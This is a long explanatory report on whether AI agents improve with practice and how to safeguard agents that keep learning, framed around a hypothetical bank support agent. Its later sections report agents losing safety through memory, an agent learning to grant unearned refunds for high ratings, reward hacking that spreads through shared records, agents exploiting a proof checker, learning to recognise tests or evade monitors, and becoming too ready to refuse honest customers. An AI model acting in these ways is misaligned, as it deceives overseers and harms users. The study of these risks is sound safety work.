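A single copy of an agent finds the problem that affects 1% of customers, so the extra copies help by finding much rarer ones. These still matter in a job that demands very high reliability, and new ones keep appearing. If a new kind of fraud turns up in one chat in 10,000, an agent that handles 50 chats a day will see it about once in 200 days, while a thousand copies will together see it about five times a day.

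Events since then fit the gradual part of the forecast fairly well. Dreaming pools lessons across agents, but it stores them in notes rather than in model weights. Cursor updates Composer's shared weights from its users' work, with modest gains. Neither has yet produced a shared model that absorbs the expertise of many professions.

### Obstacles to a shared model

Many valuable lessons, such as the ten-day block, apply to only one customer. A consolidator that looked for patterns across a hundred banks would either discard that rule or turn it into vague advice to check for blocks. The same problem arises in Patel's example of the biologist who judges dots on her own laboratory's slides. Pooling is better suited to general skills, such as noticing when one account change might prevent another, while local rules need to be stored separately. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed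 Agents* describes an arrangement in which all of an organization's agents can read a common store but write only to separate stores for each user.

Confidentiality limits the pooling of lessons, even when a lesson would help everyone. A bank's contract may forbid its AI supplier from using customer conversations to improve a shared model. Removing names is not always enough, because a lesson about how the bank detects fraud could help a competitor or a criminal. Anthropic's memory stores log which session each memory came from, and developers can redact entries, but nobody can reliably trace or redact a lesson stored in a model's weights.

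Reviewing past sessions also requires keeping them. Dreaming is not available under Anthropic's zero-data-retention terms unless the customer hosts the agents itself, and Managed Agents as a whole are not eligible for work under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Hospitals and banks have a great deal of specialized experience to learn from, but they may be among the customers least able to share it.

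Giving each customer separate weights would keep their lessons apart but require more storage, training and testing. A full copy of a 100-billion-weight model takes 200 GB, so copies for a thousand customers would take 200 TB. Adapters with 1% as many weights would take only 2 TB, so storage need not be the main expense. Training and testing are harder to reduce, since monthly updates for a thousand customers would require 12,000 rounds of tests a year, instead of 12 for one shared model.

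*Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* describes a method that could reduce the amount of training needed. A second network, trained once, turns a customer's past sessions into a low-rank adapter in a single pass, without further training. A separate store keeps the exact details. The bank would still have to test each adapter, and its staff could not check the card rule by reading one.

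Finally, developers may replace the model before its accumulated lessons have justified the effort of collecting them. An adapter works only with the model it was made for. Written lessons are easier to transfer, and in Tablan and colleagues' banking test each model benefited from the other's notes, but transfer does not always work. Ye, Dong and colleagues found that smaller models got worse at mathematics when they simply read lessons from an 8-billion-weight model, but that training them to imitate the larger model as it used the lessons did help. A bank that keeps its original episodes can have each new model write its own lessons from them, if the bank's privacy rules allow it to keep the records that long.

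## Measured evidence on whether agents improve with practice

Suppose the bank's agent resolves 60% of its chats without human help in January and 70% in June. The lessons it saved may have caused the improvement, but the customers' problems may also have become easier, or the bank may have switched to a better model. To find out, the bank would have to know how the same agent would have handled June's customers with an empty memory.

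### Gain and normalized gain

A high score is no proof of learning either. An agent with a strong model may get most cases right on its first day and never improve, while an agent with a weaker model improves every week and still scores lower. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each agent on the same problems in two ways. In the stateful run, the agent keeps what it has saved from earlier problems. In the stateless run, it starts every problem afresh. The gain on problem t is

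gₜ = score on t with experience − score on t without experience

Anything that makes a problem easy or hard for that agent affects both scores, so the difference isolates the effect of experience.

To compare tasks with different scoring scales, the researchers divide the average gain by the room for improvement, or headroom:

Normalized gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without)

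An agent that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, on a task with a maximum score of 1, has a normalized gain of 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, meaning it achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a gain of 0.25, although its score rose by only a third as much. The measure is very sensitive near the maximum, where a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 gives −1.

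### Six tasks with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues built six tasks in which all the problems share a hidden structure that a model could not know from its training. Ordinary test questions would not show learning, because test designers try to make them unrelated. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that early problems taught something useful for later ones.

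| Task | Problems | What the agent can discover | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the important code is and how to run the tests | A working fix in few steps |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | The full set of channels, including silent ones | A close match with the true set |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which factors matter across five differently coded studies | Better estimates than the study's overall average |
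| Answering questions about a database | 40 | What the obscure table and column names mean | A correct answer after few queries |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | Profit |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates that groups of products share | Accurate forecasts |

In the database, for example, electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices for the other two product groups are in dollars. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries for later questions. After question 20, the researchers create concept drift by adding a column of updated electronics prices and leaving the old one in place. An agent that relies on its earlier notes can then write a query that runs without error but returns an outdated answer.

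In the radio task, the set of channels is fixed, but the agent sees more of them in later scans as they become active, so it should add to its list rather than replace it.

The benchmark's name is sometimes shortened to CL-Bench, but it is separate from the CL-bench on learning from supplied texts.

### What the agents gained

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and learning method, and ran all but one of them five times on each task. The simplest method, plain context, did best. It keeps the whole history in the context window for as long as it fits. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it captured 25.4% of the available headroom (95% confidence interval ±3.6 points). The results by task, calculated from the total scores, varied widely.

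| Task | Plain context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 71% | 65% | 75% | 42% |
| Database | 25% | 44% | 11% | 36% |
| Radio signals | 24% | 35% | 23% | 20% |
| Bug fixing | 23% | 6% | 8% | 27% |
| Survival estimates | 7% | −13% | 16% | −3% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% | −2% |
| Average | 25% | 24% | 18% | 20% |

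Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the best system's average. Without that task, the average would be 16%. The task's imaginary retailer deletes its older sales data each year, but the agent's own files carry over, so part of the gain comes from having records that the stateless agent never sees.

In 16 of the 72 combinations of system and task, the agent scored lower with experience than without it, though some of these differences could be due to chance. All 16 were in bug fixing, survival estimates or poker. The largest drop was in poker, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the usual unit for poker winnings) over 120 hands, compared with 317 when it started each hand afresh. It may have wrongly applied its notes on one opponent to the next. The same system had a 16% gain on survival estimates, but its scores were below zero both with and without experience,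 so it would have done better to report the study's average for every group of patients.

The evidence is mixed for Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain context beat the notepad by 7 points. With GPT-5.4, plain context captured 20.1% and cost $18.40 for a full run, while ACE captured 8.6% and cost $62.80. But Mem0 with GPT-5.4 matched plain context at 20.2%, and the notepad did slightly better than plain context with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is safer to conclude that these memory systems add little when most of the history fits in the context window. If a bank's agent works for months, most of its history will not fit.

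The confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty, because the researchers ran each stateless baseline only once. GPT-5.4's stateless poker winnings ranged from 65 to 142 big blinds across the systems built around it, although none of those systems could use experience in those runs. Some of the spread may come from differences in the systems' prompts, and some is probably luck.

Newer models may do better, but in late November 2026 the official leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same 12 systems, with no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. Its averages differ slightly from the paper's. Plain context and Claude Code tie at 24.1% when using Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Mem0 scores 22.4% and plain context 18.9% when using GPT-5.4. None of the systems updates its model's weights.

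### Splitting the gain into stability and plasticity

Two agents with the same gain may have earned it differently. One may carry lessons over when conditions change, while the other has to learn afresh each time but does so quickly. Asawa and colleagues separate these abilities by dividing each task into stretches with constant conditions, such as one poker opponent or one version of the database. On the first problem of a stretch, the agent has only its earlier experience to go on. On the others, it has also seen the new conditions. If f is the share of problems that open a stretch, then

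Stability part = f × (average gain on first problems) / headroom

Plasticity part = (1 − f) × (average gain on the other problems) / headroom

The two parts add up to the normalized gain. Suppose the agent that improved from 0.40 to 0.55 faced 20 problems in four stretches, so f is 4/20, or 0.2. If its average gain was 0.05 on the first problem of each stretch and 0.175 on the rest, its stability part is 0.2 × 0.05/0.60, or about 0.02, and its plasticity part is 0.8 × 0.175/0.60, or about 0.23.

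The stability part is small partly because few problems come first in a stretch. If the agent had gained 0.15 on every problem, it would have lost nothing at the changes, but its stability part would still be only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for plasticity. The split is therefore useful for comparing two agents on the same part, but not for comparing one agent's stability with its plasticity.

The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest stability component, while plain context and Claude Code had the most plasticity. ACE, and plain context with GPT-5.4, showed almost no stability. At the bank, an agent with so little stability might learn the card procedures well, then gain nothing from them on the first day after the rules change.

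The records show how agents failed on each count. In one sales forecast, an agent decided from its latest score that it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. The score then fell slightly, so the next year the agent predicted growth of 16% a year, reaching 580. The agent relied on the score over years of evidence, even though the score was noisy and covered 75 predictions, so it could not show which of them was wrong.

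In the survival task, another agent found that the data for its fifteenth study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. Earlier studies had covered these variables. The agent decided that the 28 groups did not apply to this study and gave them all the same estimate.

### A board game played again and again

An agent can write down the meaning of a database column in one line, but some skills take people dozens of attempts to learn. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests one such skill, playing Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because models were unlikely to have learned it in training. The part used in the test takes an experienced player two to four hours and has 21 objectives.

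In the first results, from July 2026, models played up to 30 times in a row. They had the rules and a card database, could keep notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs counted. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player achieved. Newer models scored a little higher than those of a year earlier, but they did so from their first playthrough.

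The agents repeatedly made the basic mistake of rushing towards objectives without first dealing with threats, so they took more damage than an expert would. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage and can play about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards per round and lasts about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards per round and lasted fewer than 8 rounds. They also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

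When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later, more detailed guide helped more. So the models could make some use of good lessons, but they did not write such lessons themselves.

#### A control, an audit and human players

The first version of the test had no separate run without practice. Epoch AI added one in late July and defined a learning score:

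Learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best score in a run of only two playthroughs

The agent in the short run is told that both playthroughs count. Both figures are the best of two playthroughs, so a longer run does not score higher just because it has more chances to get lucky.

Epoch AI also hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the original version. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI's regularly updated page on the benchmark, summarizes the audit. The auditors found the game itself very well constructed, apart from a software bug that Epoch AI later fixed, but they were more critical of it as a test of learning. The agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of strategies, and the auditors thought the setup did too little to bring out what the models could do. They suggested making agents reorganize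 their notes regularly and warning them before compaction.

Epoch AI declined both suggestions because it wants to measure whether agents manage their notes and cope with compaction unaided. That suits a bank that will use an agent as sold, but a better harness might get more learning out of the same model. The settings do affect scores. When compaction came earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower, each a difference of more than two objectives.

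From mid-July to mid-August, 15 people played the same version through a text interface, for up to 60 paid hours each. They came from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and their experience with the game varied. Two dropped out. The best player completed all 21 objectives. Epoch AI measured people's learning by comparing their last two playthroughs with their first two, because a person cannot forget earlier playthroughs and start again. This may inflate their learning scores, since they knew their first playthroughs did not count.

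#### The banned card and the results in October

GPT-6 Astra then scored far higher than earlier models. Much of the jump involved one card that let it avoid most of the game's problems with damage and travel. The best human player had used the card too, and Epoch AI considered it a legitimate approach. But Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure broad skill at the game rather than the discovery of a single trick. Tests on several other leading models suggested that the ban made little difference to their scores.

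The ban is debatable in a test of learning, because an agent that finds a powerful shortcut through practice has learned something valuable, and many lessons at the bank are such shortcuts. But without the ban, one lucky discovery could hide an agent's continued failure to improve at anything else. Even with the card banned, leading models now average above the median human player and occasionally match the best one.

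By October 2026, agents were improving with practice. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two to three. Five objectives are almost a quarter of the total, but this gain is the highest of several results, so a repeat might well give a smaller one. At the time of the July audit, learning scores had been either negative or indistinguishable from zero.

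Better models are the most likely reason for the change. Epoch AI reports that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores. It also changed the compaction settings and clarified the instructions during the summer, which could explain part of the improvement.

### Five linked assignments for an expert

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests work that looks much more like a job. Its 120 tasks each consist of five assignments, or levels, for one professional role, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, the agent works for a team that maintains an old computer chip design:

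1. It lists the fixes in newer versions that affect the team's chip.
2. It uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter.
3. It adapts the fixes to the old design and tests them.
4. It checks the patched design for security.
5. It writes a notice for customers about the faults in chips already sold.

The researchers tested 17 combinations of a frozen model and a harness. In the first trial, the agent had one submission per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed, and could revise and resubmit once.

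| Agent | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, feedback and a second submission | Tasks completed in full, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 28 of 120 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 23 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 21 |

Across all 17 combinations, the median improvement from the first trial to the second was 5.3 percentage points. One agent got slightly worse.

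#### What the scores mean without a memory-off control

The agents kept their memories and skills from one task to the next in both trials, so the exam has no stateless run for comparison. The 5.3 points measure the combined effect of feedback and a second attempt. An agent might sometimes pass on a second attempt without feedback, and each extra pass opens further levels. *Continual Learning Exam* describes the missing comparison, in which the harness is reset before each task and everything else stays the same.

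Higher pass rates at later levels don't prove learning either, because an agent reaches those levels mostly in tasks that suit it. In the second trial, the typical agent passed 55% of the second levels it reached and 80% of the fifth levels. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of passing each level, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. An agent that never learns will pass, on average, 60% of first levels, 75% of the second levels it reaches and 84% of the third levels it reaches.

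The levels also become stricter. A submission must meet every requirement on a checklist, which averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. If an agent met each item 97% of the time, independently, it would pass about 56% of first-level checklists and 33% of fifth-level ones. This effect works in the opposite direction and could hide real learning.

The exam is better evidence of how well agents carry out long, connected work than of whether they improve with practice. The best agent finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Later levels often depend on earlier files, and 88 of the 120 tasks refer to them explicitly. An agent can continue a project by finding last week's spreadsheet in its folder without having become any better at the job.

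Exam scores also depended heavily on the harness. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the second trial and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. The gap is twice the median improvement from feedback. Better memory could explain it, but so could better tools or instructions. Newer models did not always score higher, since Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7% of levels and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 33.7%.

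A control would be fairly easy to add, because a tester can start an agent at any level and supply the files from earlier levels. One agent could work through the first two levels, while a copy with no experience could start at the third with the same files. Any consistent difference at the third level would then come from what the first agent had learned.

### How the order of tasks changes the result

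Even a test with a proper control can give a misleading result if its tasks have little in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) compared two ways of arranging tasks in coding, research and language reasoning. Compositional streams are designed so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while naive streams are assembled without ensuring that anything is reusable.

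The naive streams did little to distinguish good memory designs from bad ones. The compositional streams showed more clearly which designs learned well from new experience. On naive streams and new tasks, memory often produced only small gains and sometimes made the agent worse.

If an agent fails to improve on a naive stream, its memory may be poor or there may have been nothing to learn. A compositional stream can identify which memory works better, but may exaggerate how much that memory would help in a real job. At the bank, giving the agent one lost-card chat after another would test whether it can reuse the lesson, but measuring how often it gets to do so would require the bank's ordinary mix of chats.

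The order of tasks can affect an agent's score about as much as the choice of model. *LifeMem* (2026) tested one memory system on the same tasks in different orders. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 44.1 when similar tasks came together and 39.6 when they came in random order. With a DeepSeek model, the scores were 48.0 and 44.3. Adding new records to memory in batches of five of the same kind recovered 45% of the loss with GPT-4o-mini and 65% with the DeepSeek model. The bank cannot control the order in which customers call, but it could group similar cases before the agent updates its memory.

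Another remedy is to store lessons from different kinds of task separately. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes agents that repaired code in 27 randomly ordered streams of tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents with a separate memory for each kind of task scored 0.055 higher than agents that never updated their memory, and 0.063 higher than agents with one shared memory. The shared memory was slightly worse than a memory that was never updated because instructions that helped with one kind of repair could interfere with others.

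*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) covers five fields, each with a sequence of 100 increasingly difficult tasks, so an agent's scores could fall along the sequence even while it learns. The researchers therefore compared agents' results in sequence with their results when each task was run independently. Agents generally did better in sequence, but the size of the benefit varied widely between models and fields.

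### Where the tests agree and where they differ

Tests comparing agents with and without experience consistently show that practice can help, but that agents still miss most of the available improvement. In Tablan and colleagues' banking experiment, for example, Mistral Large achieved 11% of its available improvement with corrections, and Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 20% (measured as normalized gain).

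The clearest disagreement is between Continual Learning Bench, where agents improved with experience in June, and Epoch AI's board game, where they did not in July, even though the models were only slightly different. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of lesson the agents had to learn. All 12 systems on Continual Learning Bench gained from experience with the database, the radio signals and the sales forecasts, where an agent can record a fact or keep some data and use it directly. In poker, the task most like the board game, no system captured more than 7% of its headroom and five did worse with experience. An agent that learns that an opponent calls too often still has to turn that into good decisions with different cards.

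The conditions differed too. An agent with plain context could often look back at everything that had happened, while the board-game agents had their context compacted several times in each playthrough and had to rely on their notes.

On this evidence, the bank's agent would probably learn the ten-day block from experience sooner than it would learn to recognize a fraudster. Epoch AI's October results suggest that newer models are getting better at learning skills of the second kind. Nobody has yet published those models' scores on Continual Learning Bench, which could show whether they are also less easily misled by what they remember.

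The tests provide little evidence about long practice. The longest sequence on Continual Learning Bench has 120 hands of poker, whereas an agent that handles 50 chats a day gets through 120 in less than three days. Epoch AI tried extending its runs from 10 playthroughs to 18 but stopped in September because the extra practice had little effect. It has not published longer runs with Claude Opus 5.5, the model that improved the most over the first 10 playthroughs.

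## Testing and safeguarding an agent that keeps changing

Suppose the bank tests its agent on March 1 with 3,000 simulated callers who try to talk it out of a security check, and the agent refuses them all. By the usual statistical standards, its failure rate is below about 0.1%. By June the agent has saved 900 new lessons, and the bank has retrained one of its adapters twice. Nobody has tested the updated agent that customers now talk to, so the estimate applies only to the March 1 version.

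### How test results go out of date

An agent can change for the worse without an attacker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three ways this could happen to its imaginary coding assistant:

- It learns methods of attack from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons.
- Users object when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so it learns to give way to objections.
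- It learns to recognize tests and behaves more carefully in them than in ordinary use.

The second is a danger for the bank if its agent learns from customer ratings, because nearly every customer who objects to a security question is honest.

Pacchiardi and colleagues say that evaluators should ideally test a system after every update, but that this is infeasible when the system updates often and differently for each user. Frequent updates also make it more likely that a fault gets past testing. Suppose 1% of updates introduce a serious fault and testing catches 90% of those faults. The chance that at least one fault reaches customers in a year is then 0.2% with two updates and 22% with 250.

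The LessWrong series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* asks which other safety techniques will work less well as agents get better at learning. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data may be less effective, because the agent may read the same material on the job and remember it. Monitoring may also be less effective, because an agent that can see which of its actions a monitor flags may learn from this how to get past the monitor.

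### Inspecting and undoing an update

The risk depends a great deal on where the agent stores what it learns.

| Update | Inspection | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Written note | Staff can read it | Staff can delete one note and keep the rest |
| Code, such as a check in the address tool | Engineers can read it, test it and scan it for known flaws | Engineers can restore the previous version, unless newer code depends on the change |
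| Weights | Nobody can read the lesson, so the bank has to test behavior | The bank can restore a saved copy, but loses everything the model has learned since |

Notes are the easiest to control, but only if someone reads them. If ten copies of the agent write a total of 300 notes a week and each note takes two minutes to check, a reviewer needs ten hours a week. A thousand copies writing at the same rate would need 25 full-time reviewers.

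Even careful readers can miss faults in code, and agents have been poor at finding them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 371 software projects to turn into tools, all containing hidden malicious code. The best of six models refused 7.3% of them. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised its refusal rate, but only to 69.0%.

### Agents that became less safe as they learned

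Shao and colleagues also tested whether ordinary learning makes agents less safe. In one experiment, a coding agent repaired software for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its work. In another, a system spent 20 rounds revising an agent's workflow, the sequence of model calls its harness runs, to raise the agent's score on coding problems. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful programs.

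| What changed | Refusals before learning | Refusals after learning | Refusals after learning, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The improved workflow made three attempts at each problem, and a model then combined them into one answer. This looked harmless, but for a harmful request the model tended to choose the most complete attempt, which was also the most dangerous. The memory agent's safety instruction, to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, helped but did not restore the original behavior.

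Training the weights had a similar effect. Models that trained on coding problems they had written themselves gradually became less safe in every case. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

An agent's memory can change its behavior suddenly. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had connected refunds with high ratings, and its behavior on the test questions had collapsed. This was a single run with only ten test questions at each check, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the bank's agent could easily learn the same lesson about refunding fees, and a monthly test might not detect the change for weeks.

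In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that harmless experience alone can make an agent less safe. They gave seven models memories from harmless web or household tasks without changing their weights. On three safety tests, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 21 comparisons. For GPT-4o as a web agent, it rose from 37% to 50%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17% to 23%.

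A longer prompt could itself make a model less careful, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In this version of the experiment, GPT-4o's rate was 37% without memories, 51% with them and 38% with the extra instructions, so the increase came from the content of the memories. Most of them described how to complete a task, and none described when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made the agent even less safe.

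This limits what the bank can achieve by reading notes one at a time. A reviewer could approve 900 notes that are each correct and still end up with an agent that acts too readily.

### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent's behavior can also change because of other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent was counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

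Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions. Software labelled a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The difference between 7% and 94% exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the team instructions also said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents were told this, 30 of 68 cheated. In a more controlled experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

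Catching a cheat did not fully stop its spread. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Agents may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, but even a rejected one showed them code that passed the test. A bank that leaves a rejected cheat in its agents' shared memory, with a warning attached, may still be teaching agents to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat works better.

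Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent warned its team, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

The results are less clear about lasting change. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that chance could explain. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from one planted cheater until 30% of agents cheated, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The experiments show that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a team, but not that a bad example changes it permanently.

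A Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures had a similar outcome, though no one had planted a cheat. According to the technology site tbreak, one agent found a hole in the software that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents examined the fakes and filed complaints without human prompting.

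### Safeguards and what they miss

The bank can apply much of what software companies already do when they update a program.

| Safeguard | How the bank could use it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Each update must pass a fixed set of old cases, including attempts to skip security checks | Behavior that no case covers |
| Staged release | The updated agent handles 1% of chats first | Rare faults, and harm that appears late |
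| Version history and rollback | The bank keeps earlier versions and can restore them | Actions the agent has already taken |
| Write permissions | Agents can save notes on their own cases, but only staff can change shared rules | Mistakes by those who have permission |
| Expiry dates | A rule lapses after 90 days unless someone confirms it | Harm before the rule expires, and rare rules that lapse while the bank still needs them |
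| Human review | A person approves every lesson about identity, payments or fraud | Lessons that look minor, and errors by hurried reviewers |

Write permissions matter most when someone tries to plant a false lesson. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) distinguishes permission to store information from authority to influence what the agent does. If a caller says that a branch manager has exempted him from security checks, the agent can record that he said so, but it should not be able to turn his statement into a rule. Honest information can cause the same problem if the agent gives it more authority than it had, for example by treating a manager's exception for one customer as a general policy.

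Regression tests can also miss a slow decline. Suppose the bank compares each version with the one before and accepts a drop of up to half a percentage point as noise. After 50 updates, the agent could be 25 points worse without failing a test. The bank should also compare each version with the original.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a limit on how far a system may drift from its tested state before it needs retesting. Choosing a measure of drift is difficult because a dangerous change can have little effect on an average. Suppose the agent used to refuse a certain fraudulent request 99% of the time and now grants it 99% of the time, and the request comes up in one chat in 10,000. This adds about 0.0005 to the average KL divergence from the original agent. If the agent also goes from using two greetings equally often to using one of them 60% of the time, that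 harmless change adds 0.02, over 40 times as much. To be useful, the limit would need a separate measure of drift on security requests.

Sometimes the bank will want to know whether a particular lesson does harm. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a test for this. The researchers freeze an agent's store, then compare its results on later tasks with those from a copy that lacks only that lesson. On a series of 40 database tasks, they froze the store after the 30th task and used the last ten for the comparison, with five repetitions, which gives 50 pairs of runs for each lesson. Testing 300 lessons this way would take 15,000 runs with one lesson removed, plus 50 with the complete store. The bank could practically test its most important lessons this way, but not all of them.

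Staged release uses real customers to find faults that the tests missed, but it is slow to find rare ones. If the agent handles 50,000 chats a day and the new version receives 1% of them, it handles 500. A fault that affects one chat in 10,000 then has a 5% chance of appearing on the first day and about a 50% chance of appearing within two weeks. Customers are also unlikely to complain about some faults, such as refunds they did not deserve.

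### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an earlier version is the most dependable way to stop an agent from using a bad lesson, and OpenAI did this to withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Restoring doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid or fix bad advice it has already given. Other agents may also have copied the lesson, a consolidation job may have merged it into a general rule, and the bank may have trained an adapter on chats in which the agent followed it. Any of these could bring the lesson back if the bank restores only the original store.

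The bank therefore needs a record of each lesson's sources and of everything later built from that lesson. It could then find every note, skill and adapter that depends on the bad refund, and remove or rebuild each one. This is practical for notes and code, but for weights it means going back to a copy from before the bad refund and repeating all later training without it.

Chen and colleagues' survey of 683 papers finds little evidence on how well it works to repair what came from a bad entry or to retest the agent once it has resumed learning. They also point out that recovery is harder to prove than an attack. One success shows that an attack works, but to show that the bank has removed a lesson, someone has to check every place where it could become active again. A test right after the rollback is not enough, because the agent may relearn the lesson from its old records a month later.

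### Testing where an agent could end up

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the different ways an agent could change as it learns. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long simulated jobs with different users, some of them hostile. At regular intervals, they would test each copy's abilities and behavior, pausing its learning so that it doesn't learn how to pass the tests. The results would show how often ordinary work leads to a bad outcome, and would provide data for training a monitor to predict how a deployed agent will change.

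They acknowledge two obstacles that could defeat this plan. Small differences in experience may lead to very different behavior, as a single refund did in Shao and colleagues' simulation. Long-range prediction would then fail, much as it does for weather. If two copies came to behave very differently, that would prove this problem exists, but no number of well-behaved copies could rule it out. An agent may also have several stable patterns of behavior, and the simulations may never reach the dangerous one.

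A developer can reduce both problems by limiting how much an agent learns between tests. If simulations covered 1,000 chats, the bank could stop its agent from saving lessons after 1,000 real ones until it passed new tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest automatic circuit breakers, which would pause learning or roll it back when a monitor can no longer predict the agent's behavior. These limits slow the agent's learning, and the bank may change its card rule while the agent is waiting for a test.

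If researchers could identify the internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, software could also check after each update whether those features still worked. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks this might reveal damage before it affects behavior, but says that mature methods for tracking such features as a model learns do not yet exist.

### When learning makes an agent safer

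A frozen agent also has a safety problem, because it repeats a dangerous mistake with every customer until someone changes it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a possible virtuous cycle in which monitors flag suspected failures during use, people investigate them, and developers use the findings to improve the model's training. The paper also notes that continual learning for large agents is still mostly unsolved.

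Some evidence supports the optimistic view. Fallah and colleagues trained an agent that became much better at resisting attempts to talk it out of its rules, though the feedback it received was unusually accurate.

Zhao and colleagues found more mixed results when agents learned from both harmless and harmful tasks. Agents whose memory included examples of refusing harmful requests showed a much smaller decline in safety, but they also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had become too ready to refuse. Agents that stored examples of carrying out harmful requests became steadily less safe.

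Whether learning helps therefore depends largely on which examples the agent keeps. The bank could save cases where the agent correctly stopped a fraudster and cases where it correctly helped an unusual but honest customer. It would then have to measure both how often the agent helps fraudsters and how often it refuses honest customers, because an agent that refuses everyone would pass a test made up only of fraudsters.

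### How the law treats products that learn after approval

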